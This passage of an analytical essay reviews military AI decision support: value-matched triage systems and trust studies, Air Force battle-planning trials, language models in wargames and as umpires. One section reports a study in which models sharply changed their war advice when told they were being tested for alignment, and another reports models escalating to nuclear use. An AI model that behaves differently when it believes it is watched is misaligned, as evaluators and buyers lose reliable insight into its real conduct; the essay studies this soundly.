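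The distance formula makes the choice instead of the language model, and this reduces the effect of a bias from the model's training toward answers that most people approve of. When Adams and colleagues described a set of values to a model and had it choose, this bias made it bad at imitating somebody with low scores on every attribute. Developers can also reuse the ratings for another medic without running the model again.

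The ratings themselves are often wrong. On a set of everyday moral questions, the method picked the answer closest to the target only 55 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the model and settings. On another set, about qualities of chatbot answers such as helpfulness and length, the largest model reached 68 per cent, where random guessing would get 50.

Systems have done better on triage. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios and used a simpler method, in which the instructions describe the attribute and the model chooses. Their best system picked the intended option about 85 per cent of the time. But they had written the options so that readers could easily see which attribute each one expressed, and choices about real casualties are less clear-cut. McVay and colleagues report that their matched systems came significantly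 closer to the target than an unmatched model, both on each of the four attributes and when aiming at all four of a real participant's scores at once.

This is a new kind of model of the judge that uses a language model to read the case. It captures only part of the medic's judgement. Somebody else has already examined the patients, described them and listed the options. The scores record which of those options the medic prefers, but not how he notices that a quiet patient is bleeding internally, and the system can only choose from the list. The formula also gives every attribute equal weight, although a medic may care far more about one than another.

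### Early results on trust

An alignment score measures how closely a machine's decisions match a given person's. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, calculate it from the whole pattern of a person's decisions, because somebody who usually tries to save the most lives will not do so every time. They compare the person's pattern, P, with the machine's, Q, using a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

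JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of the two patterns, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly M would predict each of them. The result is 0 when the patterns are identical and, in the usual units, 1 when they have nothing in common. If a medic chooses the option that saves the most lives in 80 per cent of cases, a machine that does so in 60 per cent scores 0.03, and one that does so in 20 per cent scores 0.28. But two medics who both choose that option in 80 per cent of cases could still disagree about up to 40 per cent of the patients, so a machine can match how often a medic chooses it better than it matches his decisions about individual patients.

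The first proper test found no significant link between alignment and trust. It involved 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, and two attributes: saving the most lives, and favouring patients who would later have a good quality of life. Cohn and colleagues concluded that some scenarios were unclear and that they had asked too few questions, about 12 per attribute when their own analysis suggested they needed 30 to 50. For the next study, they added a standard estimate of how badly each patient was hurt and showed participants the options that the machine had rejected. This time they found a link with trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. They then developed a new way to score the participants, and when they applied it to the same data, they found links for both attributes.

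These changes may well have improved the measure. But a team that revises its measure until a link appears may have found one by chance, so the rescored result needs to be confirmed with new participants.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot with 263 people who had no medical training. Alignment meant that the machine made the same choice as the participant in a similar case. It correlated with trust at 0.15 among people recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among people from a paid online platform. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the machine. In their data, however, leaving out the explanation lowered trust more when the machine had disagreed with the participant, though the difference was far from statistically significant.

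### The test with military medics

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They scored each participant on the attributes and then chose two targets for the machine, those most and least like the participant. Participants saw decisions by a matched system, a mismatched system and a baseline system with no target, and rated their trust in each.

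Trust rose with the alignment score. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. Both correlations are statistically significant, but alignment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they delegated to the matched system 85 per cent of the time.

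These results are compatible, because ratings also depend on how trusting each person is. One medic may rate every system high and another may rate every system low, which obscures the effect of alignment when researchers pool the ratings. In a forced choice, each medic compares two systems by the same personal standard, so how trusting the medic is in general doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose that medics' general trust varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, that a match adds 0.45 points, and that each rating also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. If half of the ratings are for matched systems, the correlation between match and trust is

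(0.45 × 0.5) / √(0.45² × 0.25 + 1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.21

The difference between one medic's two ratings averages 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42, so the matched system gets the higher rating about 86 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented and show only that such a combination can easily arise. McVay and colleagues do not report how they calculated their correlations, and if they had already removed the differences between medics, this explanation would be weaker. But a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, so many slight preferences can still produce a figure of 85 per cent.

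The figure of 85 per cent equals the goal of the programme's second phase, which, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, was to raise the preference for matched systems over baselines from 60 to 85 per cent. But a choice between two systems cannot show that medics are willing to delegate, because a medic who would rather decide for himself still has to pick one. Cohn and colleagues also did not tell participants in their experiments whether a person or a machine had made the decisions. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of alignment, but a medic in the field would know that he was handing patients over to a machine, and people often judge the same advice differently once they know its source.

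### Virtual reality, a British trial and cyber defence

A medic who favours his own unit on a questionnaire might not do so with wounded people in front of him. McVay and colleagues therefore also tested participants in virtual reality, where they could act more freely than in the written scenarios. In their slides, the researchers claim that the attribute scores predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated, what treatment priority they marked on each casualty's tag, and how they reacted to a sudden threat. The slides give no figures for these effects, so the scores may have predicted behaviour well or only slightly.

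Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's equipment and methods in trials at two military bases in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that participants responded to scenarios on a computer and in virtual reality, then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" who was like or unlike them. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI system. Dstl had not finished its analysis when it published this account, so the trials do not yet confirm or contradict the American results.

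The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber defence and aims for delegation with no human supervising the machine's decisions. Kitware lists three goals that can conflict in cyber defence: keeping data confidential, keeping it accurate and keeping systems available. For example, an analyst who finds an intruder in a hospital's network could shut the network down, which would protect patients' records but leave doctors unable to read them. Kitware is testing software agents in simulated networks but has not reported whether analysts would delegate to them.

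DARPA now describes the programme as a study of aligning "super intelligence" to individual people, and hopes to develop a theory that predicts delegation across fields. The published experiments used ordinary language models such as Mistral, and stronger models would probably rate the options more accurately. A system would then match the medic's decisions more closely, which is an advantage only if the medic's judgement is good.

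### From likeness to wisdom

Somebody might argue from these results that a matched system is wise:

1. The trusted expert judges wisely.
2. The system decides as the expert would.
3. So the system judges wisely.

The experiments show that people tend to trust a system more when it decides as they do, which partly supports the second premise. They do not test the first premise, because the researchers matched each system to the participant rather than to a medic whom his colleagues regarded as especially wise. In the pilot with untrained people, the link between alignment and trust was about as strong as it was among the medics. The untrained participants had no triage expertise for the machine to share, so they evidently trusted it more just because it agreed with them. People may have trusted the flattering chatbot more for a similar reason.

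A medic with a strong affiliation focus favours his own unit and will tend to trust a system that does the same, but medical ethics ranks patients by need. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows priority in treating the wounded only for urgent medical reasons. *Military healthcare ethics what is new* cites Michael Reade's argument that military medics should keep the same professional ethics as civilian ones. A badly wounded soldier from another unit would have no reason to call the system's judgement wise, even if the medic trusted it.

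Earlier in the programme, Hu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the later study, gave favouring members of one's own group as an example of a lack of fairness. The later study describes a similar tendency more neutrally as affiliation focus, a dimension on which medics differ.

In the programme's defence, McVay and colleagues describe their aim as "AI beyond competence", for decisions with several right answers. On this view, a system must first be medically competent, and the medic's attributes matter only when more than one choice is medically competent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* adds that a single measure, such as the chance of survival, cannot settle real triage decisions. *From Talk to Triage* likewise argues that the right values depend on the task and the user, and rejects aligning every system to one universal set.

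This reply works for some cases. In Dstl's example of affiliation focus, the patients have comparable injuries. If two soldiers need the same treatment equally urgently and the medic can treat only one at a time, their needs do not determine who should go first, and he may do nothing wrong by starting with the soldier he knows. Matching is also useful here, even if it does not make the machine wise, because a lead medic who can predict how the system will break such ties can explain its decisions to others and take responsibility for them.

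But the method can override medical need as well as break ties. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates Kitware's software on a case in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are objectively worse, so an unmatched model treats him first. When the researchers set the system to give great weight to what patients morally deserve, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". This software demonstration was separate from the experiments on trust, but the distance formula has no built-in protection against the same result.

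A designer could add that protection by removing every option that medical ethics forbids before the system measures any distances. In the thief's case only one option would remain, so the medic's attributes would make no difference. Someone would still have to decide how much worse one patient's injuries must be to rule out choosing the other. That decision belongs to the medical profession and the public more than to the medic, so his scores can't settle it.

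It is also hard to know when several answers are right. Turek's definition requires both that trusted people disagree and that no correct answer exists. Researchers can observe the disagreement, but it does not prove that no correct answer exists, since some of the experts may be mistaken. For example, whether a medic should stay with a patient or search for others depends partly on facts. Suppose that staying raises the patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, while searching has a 20 per cent chance of finding someone whom only early treatment would save. On average, staying saves 0.3 lives and searching saves 0.2. A medic who always searches would be making a mistake in such cases, unless he had another reason to leave, and a system that matched him would repeat it.

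Personal safety is less of a factual question. Better data could show how likely a medic is to be shot while crossing a road to reach a casualty, but reasonable people would still disagree about how much risk he should accept. Here a system could more justifiably follow the medic's own preference, at least while he is the one in danger. If the system is directing other medics, their preferences matter too.

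A stronger test of wisdom would ask each medic to imagine being wounded, without knowing which unit's medic would arrive first, and to name the colleague they would most want to treat them. Researchers could match one system to that colleague and another to the medic taking part, who could then choose either system or keep the decision. If most medics still chose the system that resembled them, their trust would probably reflect agreement more than respect for good judgement.

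## Machine plans compared with officers' plans

The triage systems chose from options they were given. Military planners also have to come up with the options, and in 2025 the US Air Force began testing whether software could do this for them. The Air Force gave similar problems to people and machines and assessed how many of their plans would work.

### What goes into a course of action

Air battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. A battle manager ordered to destroy an enemy radar, for example, has to find a suitable weapon and an aircraft that can carry it there. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the battle manager Steven Mohan describes a harder order that requires one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Finding all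 of these together is slow, and he also has to consider the weather, which forces are free and the risk to civilians. A course of action puts such choices in sequence, with routes, timings and refuelling. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, people did almost all of this work themselves, with software that only presented information.

A computer can check much of such a plan against data. It can calculate whether the aircraft has enough fuel, whether the jamming starts before the bombers come within range, and whether the missile works against that kind of target. It can look up the chance that the missile gets through, although that figure is an estimate. But it cannot look up how much danger to civilians is acceptable, or whether destroying the radar is worth the aircraft that may be lost. The plan also has to fit the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation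 should achieve. Staff can check whether a plan serves the intent, but a plan can pass that check even if the intent is mistaken.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The Air Force calls its trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. For DASH-2, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write software that matches weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the project, later told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference, since the people needed 320 seconds per plan and the software 0.8. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster. The software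 was much faster than the people, but it is unclear by how much, because the two officers may have been timing different things.

Officials also described the quality of the plans differently. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". General Claude said that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor.

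Both statements can be true, because people make mistakes too. But the same error rate causes more trouble when there are more plans. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those were valid, about 90 would be invalid, while a crew with the same error rate would have about one invalid plan out of three. Checking all 300 at half a minute each would take two and a half hours.

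The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager could look at only the first few. This helps if the errors are random. But software that doesn't account for cloud will overrate infrared weapons on every cloudy day, so its top-ranked options are especially likely to contain that mistake. Similarly, the flood simulator's top-scoring plan tends to be overrated.

General Claude blamed the short development time, which is reasonable. Programmers can easily add cloud to the calculation once somebody notices it is missing. But they will not always know what is missing, and the errors in DASH-2 were subtle enough that it took expertise to spot them.

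Besides being faster, software that goes through the whole inventory of equipment could help people who take the first workable option that comes to mind. Jacob Mucheberger, another battle manager, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. A space-based sensor might be better, because it would not put a crew in danger. Similarly, the fire officer on the overpass did not think of using a rope.

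### 97 per cent and 48 per cent

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the task was to produce whole courses of action for problems ranging from an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its options met that standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

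In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund cautioned against reading too much into this comparison. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training. Most operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, though SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* notes that others were more senior. The operators had an hour for the problems, and the organisers kept them under pressure throughout. They also had to use unclassified approximations instead of the classified networks and real performance data they normally work with.

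The problems were new to the software as well. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and people, unlike the software, forgot or misremembered some of what they had read. But the company with the best tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its program could use them, while the crews had no such help. A fairer test would give the crews the same cleaned-up tables or make the software work from the original documents.

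The experiment therefore reveals little about expert intuition, which depends on cues that the crews had no chance to learn. But it suggests that a well-prepared program can apply an unfamiliar reference book under time pressure much better than people can. That ability would be useful in a war, when tired and hurried staffs may well face unfamiliar problems.

The comparison is also between the best of the seven teams' tools and people in general. If all seven tools were equally good, with 85 per cent of their plans viable in the long run, and each produced 20 plans, the luckiest tool would score about 95 per cent on average. Luck of this kind could explain a few points of the 49-point gap, but not all of it unless the number of plans was very small.

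It matters more who judged the plans viable. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated them, but neither it nor Henley names the judges, gives their standard or says whether they knew which plans came from machines. If the judges compared each plan with the briefing's spreadsheets, a program that had taken in those spreadsheets had an advantage, and a plan could pass even if the spreadsheets' figures were wrong. The 97 per cent result would be much more impressive if experienced officers assessed the plans without knowing their source, as the software maintainers did with AI-written code.

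The figure is also weak evidence that developers have solved the problem with cloud, because the simulation could not fully represent weather. Staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ashley Nguyen, who took part as an operator, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. She may have been using one of the weaker tools, or she may have found that even a viable plan needed more work.

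Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists for developing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all 13 right only 67 per cent of the time (0.97¹³). Later steps may catch earlier mistakes, so this calculation shows only that the 97 per cent figure may not hold for a whole plan.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools. The first identified what was happening, the second matched forces to it, and the third generated courses of action. A captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task said that it completed five or six with the tools. Ohlund reported that decisions were again much faster, but the analysis was unfinished. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) does not report how many of the plans were viable.

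### Language models in crisis games

By the time a staff plans an attack on a radar, its superiors have chosen the target and decided that an attack is a good idea. Fuel tables are little help with that decision. Governments and armed forces study such choices in wargames, in which players make decisions for each side and an umpire determines what happens.

In 2024 Max Lamparth and his colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the framing of the scenario and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the milder finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Developers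 have since replaced the models tested.

The experts' choices are also a doubtful standard for judging a model. None of the experts has fought a war between two nuclear powers and learned from the result, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions their intuitions about such a war deserve little confidence. A model that departs from their choices is not necessarily wrong. But a needless escalation may be impossible to undo, so there is good reason to worry more about a model that is too aggressive than about one that is too cautious.

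Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* tested more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in simulated nuclear crises that ran to more than 300 turns. The models reasoned about what their opponents were thinking and tried to deceive them. All three readily used nuclear weapons. Models played both sides, so the simulations do not show whether experts would have done better. People, too, may take risks in a game that they would not take in office.

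Payne also found that each model had its own style, much as in a tournament he and Alloui-Cros ran in 2025. The models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. If these styles carry over to advice, a headquarters that changed its AI supplier could get a different strategy for the same crisis.

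No one seems to have published a comparison of 2026 models with expert players in the same wargame, so no one can yet say whether current models have better or worse strategic judgement than the experts.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

Even a good comparison could mislead if models respond differently when their input shows that they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) put 20 models in the position of a national leader who could start a war to change another government's policy. Each scenario set five factors to low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The models rated their willingness to order the war from 0 to 100. In half of the trials, the instructions began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

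Willingness fell for every model, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also changed what the models' answers depended on. The table shows how far the answers moved when each factor went from low to high. The movement is measured in standard deviations of the model's scores so that the overall drop does not distort the comparison.

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
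|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 of the 20 models, up from three, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight on civilian victims barely changed, so the shift does not show that the models had become more humane. Giving less weight to success is not obviously wiser, since a war that is likely to fail may kill people for nothing.

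The extra sentence is an obvious hint about the answer the examiner wants, so the experiment does not show what models do when a prompt only suggests a test, or that the models were deceiving anyone. A staff officer would probably also choose his words more carefully if he knew an ethics board was listening. Whether or not a model is being deceptive, its buyer has the same practical problem, because a model that passes an openly labelled safety test may give more warlike advice once the label is gone.

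The setting also matters. Without the sentence, Chupilkin's models were on average fairly unwilling to start a war, yet Payne's models readily used nuclear weapons. Chupilkin asked for a single decision on whether to attack, while Payne's models had to respond to an opponent turn after turn. A model could be reluctant to start a war but still escalate quickly once a crisis has begun.

### Who decides what happens in a wargame

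A wargame also depends on its umpire. The players' moves alone do not determine whether an attack succeeds, so somebody has to decide. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Modern handbooks call the first method rigid and the second free. Under a semi-rigid method, the rules give a result that the umpire may change. The wargame specialist Stephen Downes-Martin regards the umpire as the dominant player, because the umpire controls the reality that everyone else sees.

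Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested what happens when a language model takes this role. He took 378 actions from nine scripted games about the aftermath of a cyber incident. Each player had claimed some chance of success and listed reasons for and against. The rulebook turned the claim into a difficulty:

difficulty = (100 − claimed percentage) / 5 + 1

A claim of 60 per cent gives a difficulty of 9. The rulebook then adds a modifier to the roll of a 20-sided die, based mainly on how many more reasons the player gave for the action than against it. In one case the die showed 10 and the modifier was 2, so the action succeeded with a total of 12 against 9. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same action freely, it set the difficulty at 12 and added no modifier, so the same roll failed.

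Epstein then had the models judge the same actions again with the same dice. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| Method | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-rigid: the model may adjust the rulebook's ruling | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Free: the model sets the difficulty itself | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Switching from one model to the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than repeating the scoring with the same model, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. The choice of judging method mattered more. If a plan depends on five actions and rulings change independently at Opus 5's rates, the chance that a second scoring would reverse at least one ruling is about 58 per cent under free judging and 14 per cent under the semi-rigid method.

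The totals can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, 24 in the player's favour and 16 against, but the number of actions passed rose only from 271 to 279. A commander who wants to know whether his own attack would work therefore can't rely on the totals being close.

Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it measures how consistent the rulings are, not whether they are right. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it starts from the player's own claim, so a player who claims a 90 per cent chance of success faces a difficulty of only 3. Professional rigid games use tables that do not depend on such claims. The experiment also had no human umpires, who might contradict themselves just as often if they judged the same game twice.

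The US Air Force plans to use AI for both sides of its wargames. In November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who heads its studies and analysis, said that its tools for exploring its own courses of action "apply equally well" to the enemy's (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He admitted that the service does not really know how to represent the fog of war, and suggested that simulating commanders' personalities might help. He also warned that adversaries may think differently. If the same kind of model wrote a plan, played the enemy and judged the result, the plan could do very well because all three shared a blind spot. Self-play left the Go program KataGo with a similar weakness, which only an unusual opponent exposed.

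### A viable plan for the wrong aim

When assessors call a plan viable, they mean at least that the forces could carry it out. That matters because a plan that depends on an infrared weapon working through cloud is useless, however good its purpose. But evacuating the care home could also be viable, if the county has enough ambulances, the gymnasium has 80 beds, and the drivers can manage the icy road. The emergency manager would still have to decide whether to move anyone.

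Tests of tactical skill usually leave this decision out. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and scored their plans on choice of targets, use of resources, timing and preservation of their side's forces. It scored compliance with the laws of war separately, because a plan can be tactically sound and still illegal. Some small models designed to run on portable equipment broke the law in nearly 70 per cent of cases. *WARBENCH* also reduced long wars to single engagements to keep the test tactical. A model could therefore earn full marks for its plan for a battle that its side had no good reason to fight. In Vietnam, for example, American units could carry out an operation successfully without bringing the end of the war any closer.

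In the DASH trials, the briefing included the commander's intent. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that he wants computers to go through every possible effect so that the staff can offer the right commander "the highest quality menu of decisions". Options drawn up to serve a given intent will probably not include abandoning it. Software could also help staff reconsider the intent, since language models have proved good at reframing moral dilemmas when asked, but the Air Force asked its tools for courses of action.

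A test could measure more than viability by hiding a reason to question the commander's intent in the briefing. For example, the order might be to protect a drifting ship, while a message on page 14 reports that the crew has left and the Navy intends to sink it. A good staff officer would stop planning and call the commander. A tool that produced ten sound plans for guarding the empty ship would still score 100 per cent for viability.

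## How decision support changes the commander's work

A planning tool that produces ten sound plans for guarding a ship can save a staff hours of work, but somebody still has to decide whether the ship is worth guarding. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Goldfarb and Lindsay, who studies military technology, argue that such questions become more important as software takes over other parts of a decision. They expect armed forces that rely more on AI to depend more on people as well, because people still have to decide what predictions are for, however easily software can make them.

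### When prediction becomes cheap

Goldfarb and Lindsay set out their reasoning in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They divide any decision into data collection, prediction, judgement and action. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph. By judgement they mean deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word and close to the part of practical wisdom that concerns aims.

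Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think this increases the demand for judgement, because a prediction is useless until somebody decides what depends on it. In the same way, cheaper bread increases the demand for butter, because people use the two together.

Suppose that software estimates the probability, p, that a building is an enemy command post and not a family's home. Let B be the value of destroying a command post and H the harm of destroying a home. On average, a strike does more good than harm if

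p > H / (B + H)

The software estimates p, the probability that a building is a command post, but somebody has to decide how the harm of destroying a home compares with the benefit of destroying a command post. If the harm is nine times the benefit, p must be above 90 per cent to justify a strike. If it is 99 times the benefit, p must be above 99 per cent. Real rules for attacks are more complicated, but they also require somebody to set limits like these. Analysts may apply the limit to ten buildings a day, while software may apply it to 1,000. If the software puts each of 1,000 buildings at 95 per cent, a 99 per cent limit allows no strikes, while a 90 per cent limit allows all of them, and about 50 will hit homes.

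Israel's use of Lavender, a program that searches databases of suspected fighters in Gaza, may be an example of this. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think that early reports that operators had only seconds to approve its suggestions were probably wrong. In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

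Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard it is to define a good result.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult aims** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

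War tends to push tasks towards the right-hand column, because a clever enemy who knows that a machine solves one problem well will change the problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in a 2025 report on military decision support that software can use physical laws to predict where a shell will land, but no amount of data can remove all uncertainty about what the enemy will do.

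*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) also explains who will do the judging. If a commander can state in advance what to do in each situation, machines can apply his judgement everywhere, and decisions move to the top. If the right choice depends on the details each time, more junior officers have to judge more often. Either way, the essay argues, a force that automates probably needs more formal procedures, and the added administration could become too complex to manage.

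Most of the achievements Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind in 2020, such as image recognition and route planning, were predictions in their sense. The tools in the DASH trials also propose plans, and a plan contains decisions about how much different things are worth. Suppose the top plan on a list sends bombers low over a town to keep them away from missiles. This makes the crews safer and the townspeople less safe. The weighting between the two came from a default setting, a developer or the examples the program learnt from, and the commander can change it only if he notices it.

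Goldfarb and Lindsay are still right that somebody has to judge correctly how much of one goal to give up for another, and a bad judgement now spoils every plan the software writes. But commanders will not necessarily spend more time judging, because the software may fill in those trade-offs by itself. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes the danger well, saying that nobody overrules the commander's judgement, but the software's ranking of the options means it is "silently precluded".

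The argument also assumes that machines are poor at judging what matters. That was a safe assumption in 2020, but language models now compare well with people at finding compromises in moral dilemmas. If they became reliable enough to advise on aims, the case for leaving the choice to a commander would depend less on economics and more on who has the right to choose.

### One decision in two headquarters

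Suppose an air headquarters has until dawn to silence an enemy radar so transport aircraft can fly past it. In a headquarters without decision support, analysts search images and intercepted signals until they find the radar beside a village. Three planners who have worked for the commander for a year each write a plan. The commander asks what they would do if the radar moved, picks the second plan and has the aircraft come in from the sea. In another headquarters, software flags four possible sites within a minute and writes 300 plans for attacking them.

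| Task | Without decision support | With decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the radar | Analysts search the images | Analysts question what the software found |
| Stating the intent | The commander talks to planners who know him | He also has to set limits that the software can apply |
| Writing plans | Planners write three | Software writes 300 |
| Checking plans | Planners check as they write | Staff check plans they did not write |
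| Choosing | He compares three plans and changes one | He starts from a ranked list |
| Answering for the result | He explains his reasons | He also explains why he relied on the software |

In *Fighting with Data* (2026), C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College gives the example of a model that flags a group of armoured vehicles as too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers analysing its output suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences. They have the model look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and it revises its assessment as evidence arrives. The soldiers spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it.

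Decision support makes it harder for the commander to state his intent. Planners who know him can guess that he will not risk a hospital to save an hour, even if his order leaves this out. He has to tell the software how close to a village a bomb may fall and how many aircraft he is willing to lose. He may not know his own limits until he sees a plan that breaks one. He will probably have to reject some plans, work out what he dislikes about them and give the software a new limit. That takes time, but it could bring out some tacit knowledge that he would never have mentioned in an interview.

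Decision support is supposed to free time for this. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that people will leave technical details to the machine and concentrate on larger choices, such as whether an attack is lawful, but says this would happen "in a perfect world". An armed force can also use the time saved to employ fewer people or attack more targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the targeting software Maven let the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps do with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, but this does not show that any of the 20 had more time to think.

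### The time it takes to check

One officer would need two and a half hours to check the 300 plans at 30 seconds each, while five officers could divide the list and finish in half an hour. One officer with 20 minutes could check 40 plans at that rate, or glance at all 300 for four seconds each.

She does not need to check them all if she only wants a plan that works. If 70 per cent of the plans are valid, as with one company's tool in the second DASH trial, and the errors are independent, she needs to check 1.4 plans on average to find a valid one. But then she is taking the first workable option, as the fire officers did, except that the software's ranking, rather than her experience, determines which option she considers first. To find the plan that best fits the commander's intent, she has to compare many more.

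Thirty seconds is also very short for checking a plan. Suppose that 90 of the 300 plans are invalid and that a 30-second look catches 80 per cent of them without rejecting any valid ones. Of the 228 plans that pass, 18 are still invalid, or about 8 per cent. If a four-second glance catches only 30 per cent, 63 of the 273 that pass are invalid, or about 23 per cent. Checking all 300 properly, at ten minutes each, would take 50 hours.

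A sensible staff would have ordinary software reject plans that fail on fuel, range or timing. The staff could then pick three that differ in kind and spend ten minutes on each, though somebody has to decide which differences count. This method does not help with a mistake that all the plans share. If they all have the village in the wrong place, an officer would do better to spend ten minutes checking the map than two and a half hours on the plans.

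### Experiments on reliance

People may also check a machine's advice too little because they trust the machine too much. Automation bias is following that advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues note that the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

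Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both mistakes in a 2024 paper, using a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants looked at aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds of only seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then got a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

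People changed their answers more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. Automation bias also depended on how much people knew about AI. Kahn and colleagues liken the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are the most overconfident.

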